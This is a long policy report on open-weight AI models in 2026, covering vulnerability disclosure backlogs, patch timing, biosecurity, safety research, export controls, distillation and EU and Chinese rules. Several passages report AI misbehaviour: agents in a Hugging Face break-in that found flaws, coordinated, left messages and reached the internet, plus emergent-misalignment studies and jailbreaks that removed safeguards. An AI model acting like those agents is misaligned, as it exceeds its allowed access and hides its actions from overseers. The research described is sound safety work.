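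Anthropic's confirmation rate is high, at 94%, but many of its reports could still be rejected, because the outside firms count a flaw as confirmed if it is real, even if someone has already reported it or the maintainer thinks it too unlikely to matter. The number of repairs is a better measure of what the project has achieved, although it lags behind the reports.

People are now the main bottleneck. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that progress depended on how quickly people could verify, report and repair the flaws the models found. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. In a message to a security mailing list, *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) described large open-source projects' processes for handling reports as "bursting at the seams".

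Z.ai has a similar backlog. On 18 August, noze found that the company's public register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 rated critical or high. Only 53 of the flaws had been publicly disclosed, and noze found no count of how many had been fixed.

Z.ai used these finds to promote GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, but they can't all be credited to the model. Several organisations contributed to the register, and Clouditera Security submitted 1,364 of the flaws. The organisations did this work before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so the total doesn't measure what the public release added. Z.ai's offer to scan open-source projects for their maintainers could help more people than a register of secret flaws, but somebody would still have to write and test the repairs.

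### How long a flaw stays open

Whether a release helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on timing. Suppose the clock starts when defenders get a new model. For any one flaw, the time during which attackers can use it is roughly:

days exposed = (F + P + I) − (H + A)

F is the number of days defenders need to find the flaw, P the days to write and release a patch, and I the days a user takes to install it. H is the defenders' head start before attackers get the model, and A is the time attackers then need to find the flaw and build an attack. If the result is zero or less, the user installs the patch before the attack is ready.

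Suppose defenders find a flaw 10 days after getting a model and release a patch 60 days later. A bank that takes 30 days to install the patch is safe on day 100. If attackers get the model at the same time as defenders and need 15 days to prepare an attack, the bank is exposed for 85 days. If defenders get the model 120 days before attackers, the attack is not ready until day 135, and the bank is already protected. A hospital that takes 120 days to install the patch is not safe until day 190, so it is still exposed for 55 days.

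The patch itself can put the hospital at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed, and a model makes that quicker. If a model cut their work from 15 days to one, the hospital would be exposed for 69 days. In Anthropic's experiment, GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours. A head start therefore helps most when users update quickly, as people do when their browsers install patches automatically.

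Anthropic's real head start was less than five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Two months after the weights were released, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. Defenders spent much of those five months finding flaws that they have not yet fixed.

That would matter less if attackers tended to find different flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and defenders find and repair 300. If attackers search independently and find 100 of the original flaws at random, about 70 would still be open on average. If they use the same model as the defenders and find the same flaws, defenders may already have repaired all 100. Defenders therefore have good reason to test their software with whatever model attackers are likely to use, and open weights let anyone do that.

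Maintainers have debated how much overlap to expect. On the same mailing list as Stanley, one contributor was tempted to assume that anyone could easily rediscover a flaw found with AI, which would make it pointless to keep the report secret while maintainers prepare a patch. Lang (2026) of Red Hat, which sells open-source software, agreed in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. If they are right, the usual 90 days of secrecy gives maintainers less protection than it used to.

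Defenders have one advantage over attackers, who must turn a flaw into a working attack after finding it, while defenders only need to repair it. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 lists Kimi K3 at 80.0 on the flaw-finding test CyberGym, close to the 83.6 of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But when the US and UK testing institutes tried K3 on the 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never reached the most serious stage, running any code it chose. The most capable closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

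A model like K3 plausibly helps maintainers more than it helps attackers. But GLM-5.3, released a month later, could build complete attacks, so that advantage may not last through many more releases.

Joshua Saxe, who led technical work on AI security at Meta before co-founding a security company, thinks defenders have gained more from AI than attackers so far. He told ChinaTalk that defenders had been fixing tens of thousands of security flaws, while attackers mostly tricked people or used flaws that were already known. He concluded that the US government should have let Anthropic and OpenAI release their strongest models sooner. His argument supports wider access to models, but doesn't show that the weights have to be public, since closed models found many of those flaws. Britain's security centre has reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, though mostly of familiar kinds.

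### Why a pandemic is harder to patch

The same steps take far longer in biology. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within about two days. Western regulators first approved a COVID-19 vaccine in December, after full trials. If an AI model had designed Moderna's vaccine in an hour, people would have got it perhaps two days earlier, because testing it, making billions of doses and delivering them took most of the time.

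A head start of four or five months would be long enough for many software repairs but too short to vaccinate most people. A company can send a software patch to millions of computers overnight at almost no cost, while people have to be vaccinated one at a time, and some refuse. In the meantime, the disease spreads by itself. If infections double every five days and nothing slows them, they double 20 times in 100 days, about a millionfold increase.

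Far fewer people can attempt a biological attack than a computer attack, which lowers the chance of a biological attack in any given year. But releasing a pathogen once could start a pandemic, whereas most computer break-ins harm one organisation.

Society can prepare some defences without knowing which virus to expect. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, cities can monitor sewage for new diseases, and building owners can improve ventilation. These measures take years to put in place, and hardly any require the public to have a model with expert knowledge of dangerous viruses. Vaccine researchers might need one, but a developer could give them supervised access.

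This is why a developer might reasonably delay a model with strong hacking skills for a few months, but remove advanced virology knowledge from the weights it releases. Some computers are closer to the biological case, because a few months' warning would do little to help their owners. A hospital scanner or factory controller, for example, may run for 20 years after its manufacturer stops issuing patches.

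### What researchers have learned from open weights

Open weights let safety researchers examine how a model works or change how it behaves, and let others repeat their experiments. How capable the model has to be depends on what the researchers are studying.

EleutherAI built its Pythia models for this kind of work. They range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were trained on the same data in the same order, and come with 154 checkpoints each. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) used them to test whether a developer could predict which passages a large model would memorise, such as those containing private information. The researchers gave each model 32 tokens from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly.

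The largest model had also memorised most of the passages that the small models had. But it had memorised many others that they had not, so the small models were poor predictors of what it would repeat. Earlier checkpoints of the largest model predicted this better. The team needed the training data and saved checkpoints as well as the final weights, and few companies publish all three.

Researchers don't always need the weights to discover a problem. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Without the weights, however, they couldn't look inside the model to see what had changed.

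In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) could study a misaligned model's internal signals because they used an open Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on bad advice until it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then averaged its internal signals during harmful and harmless answers, and the difference gave them a pattern linked to the bad behaviour. Removing this pattern greatly reduced the harmful answers, even in copies of the model fine-tuned on different harmful data. This suggests a shared cause that developers could look for, though the team tested it only in fairly small models.

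### Which research needs the strongest models

| Research | Model | What the researchers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting memorisation | Pythia, up to 12 billion parameters | Training data, and weights from many stages |
| Discovering misalignment from insecure code | GPT-4o | A fine-tuning service |
| Finding its internal pattern | Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Weights, or equivalent access to the model's internal signals |
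| Explaining the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI's private research model | Records of what the agents did, and ideally the model itself |

Neither experiment on open models needed frontier weights. Small models are also more practical, because a university group can retrain a 14-billion-parameter model many times but could rarely afford to retrain GLM-5.2 once. But the Pythia result is a reason for caution, since the behavior of small models did not reliably predict that of a larger one.

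In the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents discovered unknown flaws, shared them and divided up the work, which a small model would probably not have done. OpenAI found that the agents had used very large amounts of reasoning, and believes they learned to communicate partly from training in which agents worked as a team. Researchers who want to prevent such behaviour need a model capable of it.

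Lambert (2026), in *Lessons from the hacks*, argues that outsiders can do this work only on open models. It requires large-scale training and testing, and he considers it lucky that open models are only three to nine months behind closed models. Without open models, he thinks, the public would have to rely on companies that were too busy competing to watch their own models closely. OpenAI's record supports his worry. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't know how significant this was.

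But two outside organisations that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, did investigate OpenAI's closed models. They looked into the incident separately and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI. Structured access can therefore support research on the strongest models, so "only" is too strong. Such research still depends on the developer's cooperation, and other researchers can't repeat it without the same access. A developer is also less likely to give access to people it expects to embarrass it.

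Open weights remove that dependence. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers. Anthropic could show how easily GLM-5.3 lost its safeguards, although Z.ai might not have invited a competitor to test it. The public learned something important about the models from these tests, but only after anyone could download them.

The knowledge can also help attackers. Researchers have used open models to find strings of characters that defeat the safeguards of closed ones. Lambert, who strongly supports open models, expected in August that attackers would be able to train deliberately misaligned models in three to six months, or somewhat longer. Techniques for finding and removing a harmful pattern inside a model could also help attackers strengthen it.

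The July signatories are right that, for most safety research, openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Small, fully documented models provide much of that benefit at little risk. The case for publishing the weights of the strongest models rests on a narrower set of studies, which approved researchers could often do under supervision. A public body could choose those researchers so that companies could not turn away their critics.

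## Who gains power from open weights, and how governments have responded

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Supporters of open weights had warned for years that people who rely on a closed model can lose access at any time. They usually worried that the company would cut people off, but the order showed that a government could too. No government can take back a model that people have already downloaded, though those people still need chips to run it and someone to publish the next version.

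### The order that cut off foreign users

Khawam explains that the Commerce Department required a licence to export the models to any foreign person, including people using them over the internet. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the department's letter covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

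Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found it exposed only a few minor flaws, all already known and easy for other public models to find. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the process for doing so to be transparent and set out in law.

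The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports in *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that Amazon had told the White House about the jailbreak. It also notes that Anthropic had recently clashed with the government over military use of Claude, which led some people to suspect a political motive, though the timing alone doesn't show that there was one. Access had returned by mid-July, when Hugging Face's staff tried Fable on the logs from the break-in at their company.

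A foreign company that had built a product on Fable lost access to the model that evening, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day, and DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argued that American restrictions were making models like GLM-5.2 more attractive. The Stimson Center expected other countries to turn to Chinese models for the same reason.

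It is hard to tell how many did. Chinese models led the rankings on OpenRouter in both July and October, but that could be because of their low prices rather than the order. Still, the order gave every foreign government a good reason to keep an open model in reserve.

In July the White House began deciding which companies could use the newest closed models, according to a CNBC report republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. The Stimson Center worries that such controls, whatever their safety benefits, leave a few companies and officials deciding who may use the most powerful technology.

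### What small firms and poorer countries gain

Suppose a small software firm in Nairobi sends a model 500 million tokens a month and gets 100 million back. Z.ai charges $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written for GLM-5.2, so the firm would pay:

500 × $1.40 + 100 × $4.40 = $1,140

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 can do similar work for as little as a quarter of the cost of the leading closed models, which might charge the firm about $4,500. That saving could decide whether a small company's product makes money.

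The firm could also run the model itself. An eight-chip server at $4 per chip per hour costs about $23,000 a month, so the firm would need roughly twenty times as much work for this to save money. Until then, paying a host by the token would be cheaper, and the firm could switch hosts if one raised its prices or cut it off.

The ability to adapt a model matters as well as its price. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, points out that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model. But they can adapt an open one to a local language or legal system without waiting for an American company to decide that their market is worth serving.

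Very few countries build the models. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity, and a count of significant AI models developed in 2025: 59 in the US, 35 in China, and one each in France and the UK. Open weights have spread the use of AI much further than the ability to build it. Training models over the internet might change that, but those training runs are still far too small.

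### How many products rest on a few models

A company can build on an open model without telling its customers. The maker of Cursor, a popular American programming tool, based its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, and DoorDash has sent some internal tasks to Kimi. A US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Reuters gave these examples in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (November 2026). Airbnb replied that it runs overwhelmingly on American models and uses the Chinese ones only through approved American providers.

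*Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, repeats an estimate that Chinese models' share of the world's AI work rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. (Anysphere makes Cursor.) Any such figure is rough, because people who run a model privately don't report it.

The investigation ended with a joint report on 20 November. In it, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the China committee compared Chinese models to Huawei's telephone equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees think models could be harder to remove, because people can rename them and build them into other products.

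The comparison is fair on the difficulty of switching, since a company that has fine-tuned Qwen, written software around it and tested the result would need months to replace it. The comparison is weaker on control, because telephone networks need spare parts and updates from the manufacturer, whereas downloaded weights keep working without Alibaba's help.

A more serious worry is that thousands of products could share the same fault. The committees warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss, and they wrote in their earlier letter that Chinese models repeated Communist Party positions far more often than American models in federal tests. Companies that have a model's weights can change some of this behavior. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions the model had avoided, and published the new version. Perplexity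 knew what it was looking for, but a company can't remove a bias or security weakness it hasn't noticed, and most companies using a Chinese model won't look very hard.

### Two views of the contest with China

Hedlin and others fear that China will set the world's defaults unless American developers publish strong models of their own. The committees' report quotes a Chinese government instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning customers would find it hard to leave. According to the report, state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers keep prices low despite losing money.

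Hedlin wants the US government to promise in advance to pay developers for open models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery, but he thinks the sum would have to reach tens of billions of dollars. He would also let American open developers buy the right to train on closed models' outputs. He also argues that if America proposed safety rules for open models while having no strong open models of its own, China could reasonably see the rules as an attempt to hold back its industry.

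Dario Amodei is much less worried about whose models businesses use. In his July post for Anthropic, he mainly feared a rival state having a stronger model than America's, whether or not anyone could download it. Publishing American weights would do little to prevent that, and could even help a rival by giving it a strong American model to improve. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for gathering intelligence.

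These worries concern different kinds of power. Popular models can bring a country customers, goodwill and influence over technical standards, while a secret military model could help it win a war. A policy might address one worry and neglect the other. For example, subsidised American open models could win back customers in Africa without slowing Chinese military research.

The two kinds may also be connected. Luong argues in *Two Loops*, published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that cheap open models help Chinese factories use AI widely, which generates industrial data for better systems. If so, China could gain a manufacturing advantage even while chip controls kept its largest models behind, a possibility that Amodei's emphasis on training chips would not account for.

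### How much distillation accounts for

American developers of closed models accuse Chinese developers of building their models partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to an article in Just Security. In a joint advisory that September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a broader accusation against six companies, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

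According to the agencies, the companies hid where their requests came from by sending them through resellers known as "transfer stations". They also shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used software that switched routes when an American company blocked them. They particularly wanted the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because a student model learns more from the steps than from the answer alone.

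If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion. Marin trained its newest model on 18 trillion tokens, over a thousand times as many, so distillation on that scale could not replace the text from which a model gets its general knowledge. But developers need far fewer examples to teach a finished model how to reason or use tools. DeepSeek used only about 800,000, a twentieth of Anthropic's count, to pass some of R1's abilities to smaller models.

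Amodei thinks distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, but can't make them equal. Others doubt that it explains even that much. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, saying that Kimi K3's performance can't "be explained away by distillation". Ball's statement is more persuasive because his employer would benefit from the opposite conclusion. Lambert also considers the effect overstated and expects it to shrink as training methods change.

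Recent events offered a partial test. In October, Anthropic made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing useful. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that this cut the reasoning people could extract by 90% to 99%. In late November, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reported delays to major Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

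That fits the view that distillation matters a lot, but the US had also tightened its chip rules that month, so nobody can tell how much of the delay those rules caused. Better evidence would come from a developer that lost access to American models' outputs but kept all its chips. Such a case may be rare, since a developer blocked by one American company can try another with weaker defences.

Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes how the dispute also divides American companies. Closed developers lose money when a rival copies their work and sells it cheaply. Chip and cloud companies can profit from the copy, which may help explain why the July open letter defended distillation.

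Defences against distillation can affect people who have done nothing wrong. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it quietly gave a weaker model's answer to anyone whose request looked like distillation. According to the Stimson Center, researchers saw this as a way to hamper open-source work without telling Anthropic's users. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the launch. The company puts the false-positive rate of its newer detection system below 0.1%, which could still wrongly flag up to 1,000 of every million innocent cases.

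### American policy from 2024 to the talk of a ban

In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration issued the US government's first detailed advice on open weights. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good, and advised the government to monitor the risks, build the expertise to judge them, and be ready to act. A Commerce rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights, as the essay *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025 and encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan that summer.

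Officials became much less relaxed when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes plans to use purchasing rules, security warnings and other pressure to discourage American companies from adopting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", as was the Entity List, a register of organisations to which Americans need a licence to export certain goods.

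Uren also relays an anonymous claim, first published by Axios, that every few months leading AI companies or their allies asked the administration to ban open-weight models. The companies are unnamed, and Anthropic has denied ever seeking a ban.

Uren thought the administration was certain to list some Chinese companies. According to Zhou, it had not done so by mid-October, and on 18 November Reuters reported that it had still taken no punitive action. Officials were instead considering a rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Embarrassment would discourage some companies from using these models, and the public would get useful information, although a company might not know which models its suppliers use.

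Congress has gone further, but mainly in proposals that limit what the government itself can buy or use. Zhou describes the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, which would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the Defense Department to use models from ten named Chinese companies, or models "substantially derived" from them. An American company that fine-tuned Kimi could lose its military customers. Neither measure was law when Zhou wrote on 15 October.

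A rule on derived models will be hard to apply. A renamed copy of Qwen is plainly derived from Qwen, but the case is much less clear for a model that an American company trained from scratch and then improved with a few thousand Qwen answers. An inspector with only the finished weights might not be able to tell that those answers were used.

### The August testing framework

The White House exempted American open-weight models from its pre-release reviews of frontier models. President Trump set up the reviews in an executive order on 2 June, and officials explained the details to AI companies on 4 August. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would face testing. Submission is voluntary, though executives thought it risky to refuse.

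China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI Review Excludes US Open-Weight Models," 2026) that the US government can get access to a model up to 30 days before its release. Xinhua added that the White House did not intend to publish the review framework, and that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

Exempting open models is odd on safety grounds, because testing before release is most valuable for models that can't be recalled afterward. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* accepts that banning open models would be a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

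The exemption probably changes little for now, because American open models trail the best closed ones and few would meet the "state-of-the-art" condition. It would matter if an American company published an open frontier model, which is when a test would be most useful. The arrangement was for American developers, so it never covered GLM-5.3 or other Chinese models.

### What export controls can reach

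| Where the US can act | What it can achieve | What escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of advanced chips | Slow the training of future models | Smuggled chips, and chips made in China |
| Chips rented in data centres abroad | Stop Chinese developers from borrowing what they can't buy | Models they have already trained |
| Use of American closed models | Cut customers off within hours | Nothing much, unless somebody steals the weights |
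| American companies that host or use Chinese weights | Make the models less convenient and less respectable | Private copies, and hosts in other countries |

Trade rules such as the US Entity List can do little about weights that are already public. Z.ai has been on the list, under its old name Zhipu, since January 2025. Americans need a licence to export listed technology to the company, but they can download its models for free, as the US government's testing centre did. Adding Moonshot to the list could make it harder for the company to get chips, but it would not remove existing copies of its Kimi models.

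Controls can be more effective if they apply before a model exists. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Until then, a company that couldn't import the chips might rent them in another country. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported that the new rule and the action against distillation threatened methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

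If the rule works, it could also hurt the people whom open weights have helped most. The Nairobi firm in the earlier example would keep GLM-5.2 but might wait longer for a better model, or pay an American company more. Whether that concentrates power depends largely on what Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and other American developers publish instead. A policy that slowed Chinese releases without replacing them would leave more of the world paying for closed models from a few American companies, whose government cut foreigners off in June.

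### The European exemption and where it ends

The European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Under its timetable, the European Commission could begin fining them on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the rules began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a policy on respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to publish the weights, along with information on the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model.

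Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence fails that last condition if it restricts companies above a certain number of users or requires some commercial users to negotiate separately. Kimi K3, Amazon's Ergo and Muse Spark Open therefore probably don't qualify, while models under the MIT or Apache licence can.

A model loses most of the exemption if it is classed as posing systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10 septillion calculations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer may argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also class a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

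Marin's newest model used about a quarter of the threshold, and GPT-6 Astra about 94 times as much. The rule of thumb from earlier shows where a model like GLM-5.2, which uses 40 billion parameters per token, would cross it:

10 septillion ÷ (6 × 40 billion) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

A developer could train such a model on more than twice as much text as Marin used and remain below the limit. Computing power is easy to measure, and a limit based on it exempts small groups from the heaviest rules, but it is a crude guide to danger. The Commission can also designate smaller models, which matters for cases like GLM-5.3, whose hacking skills came from later training.

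The duties also suit closed models better. A developer can test an open model before release as thoroughly as a closed one, but after release it will learn of a serious incident involving a private copy only if someone reports it.

### Encouragement and control in China

China's leaders want the benefits of open models without giving up control over AI. In his July speech, Xi Jinping paired openness with control, which Webster traces to a much older habit. In its 2023 rules on generative AI, China promises "equal emphasis on development and security", and officials decide case by case what that means.

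Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, so Webster concludes that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because anyone who used a private model to organise a protest would still have to reach people through platforms that the state watches closely. The strongest models also need expensive hardware to run at full capacity.

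He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to bring a crackdown. The House committees cite public reports that a hacker used a Chinese open-source tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks in September and October. A similar attack on Chinese banks would give officials a strong argument for keeping the next model closed.

Uren reported in July that Beijing was considering export limits on Chinese AI, including open weights, and the House committees repeated this in November. No such rule had appeared by early December. Companies have begun to set their own conditions, as DeepSeek did in December. If Beijing did close the next generation of models, a foreign firm that had built on Qwen or Kimi could keep its copy indefinitely but would have to find a better model elsewhere.
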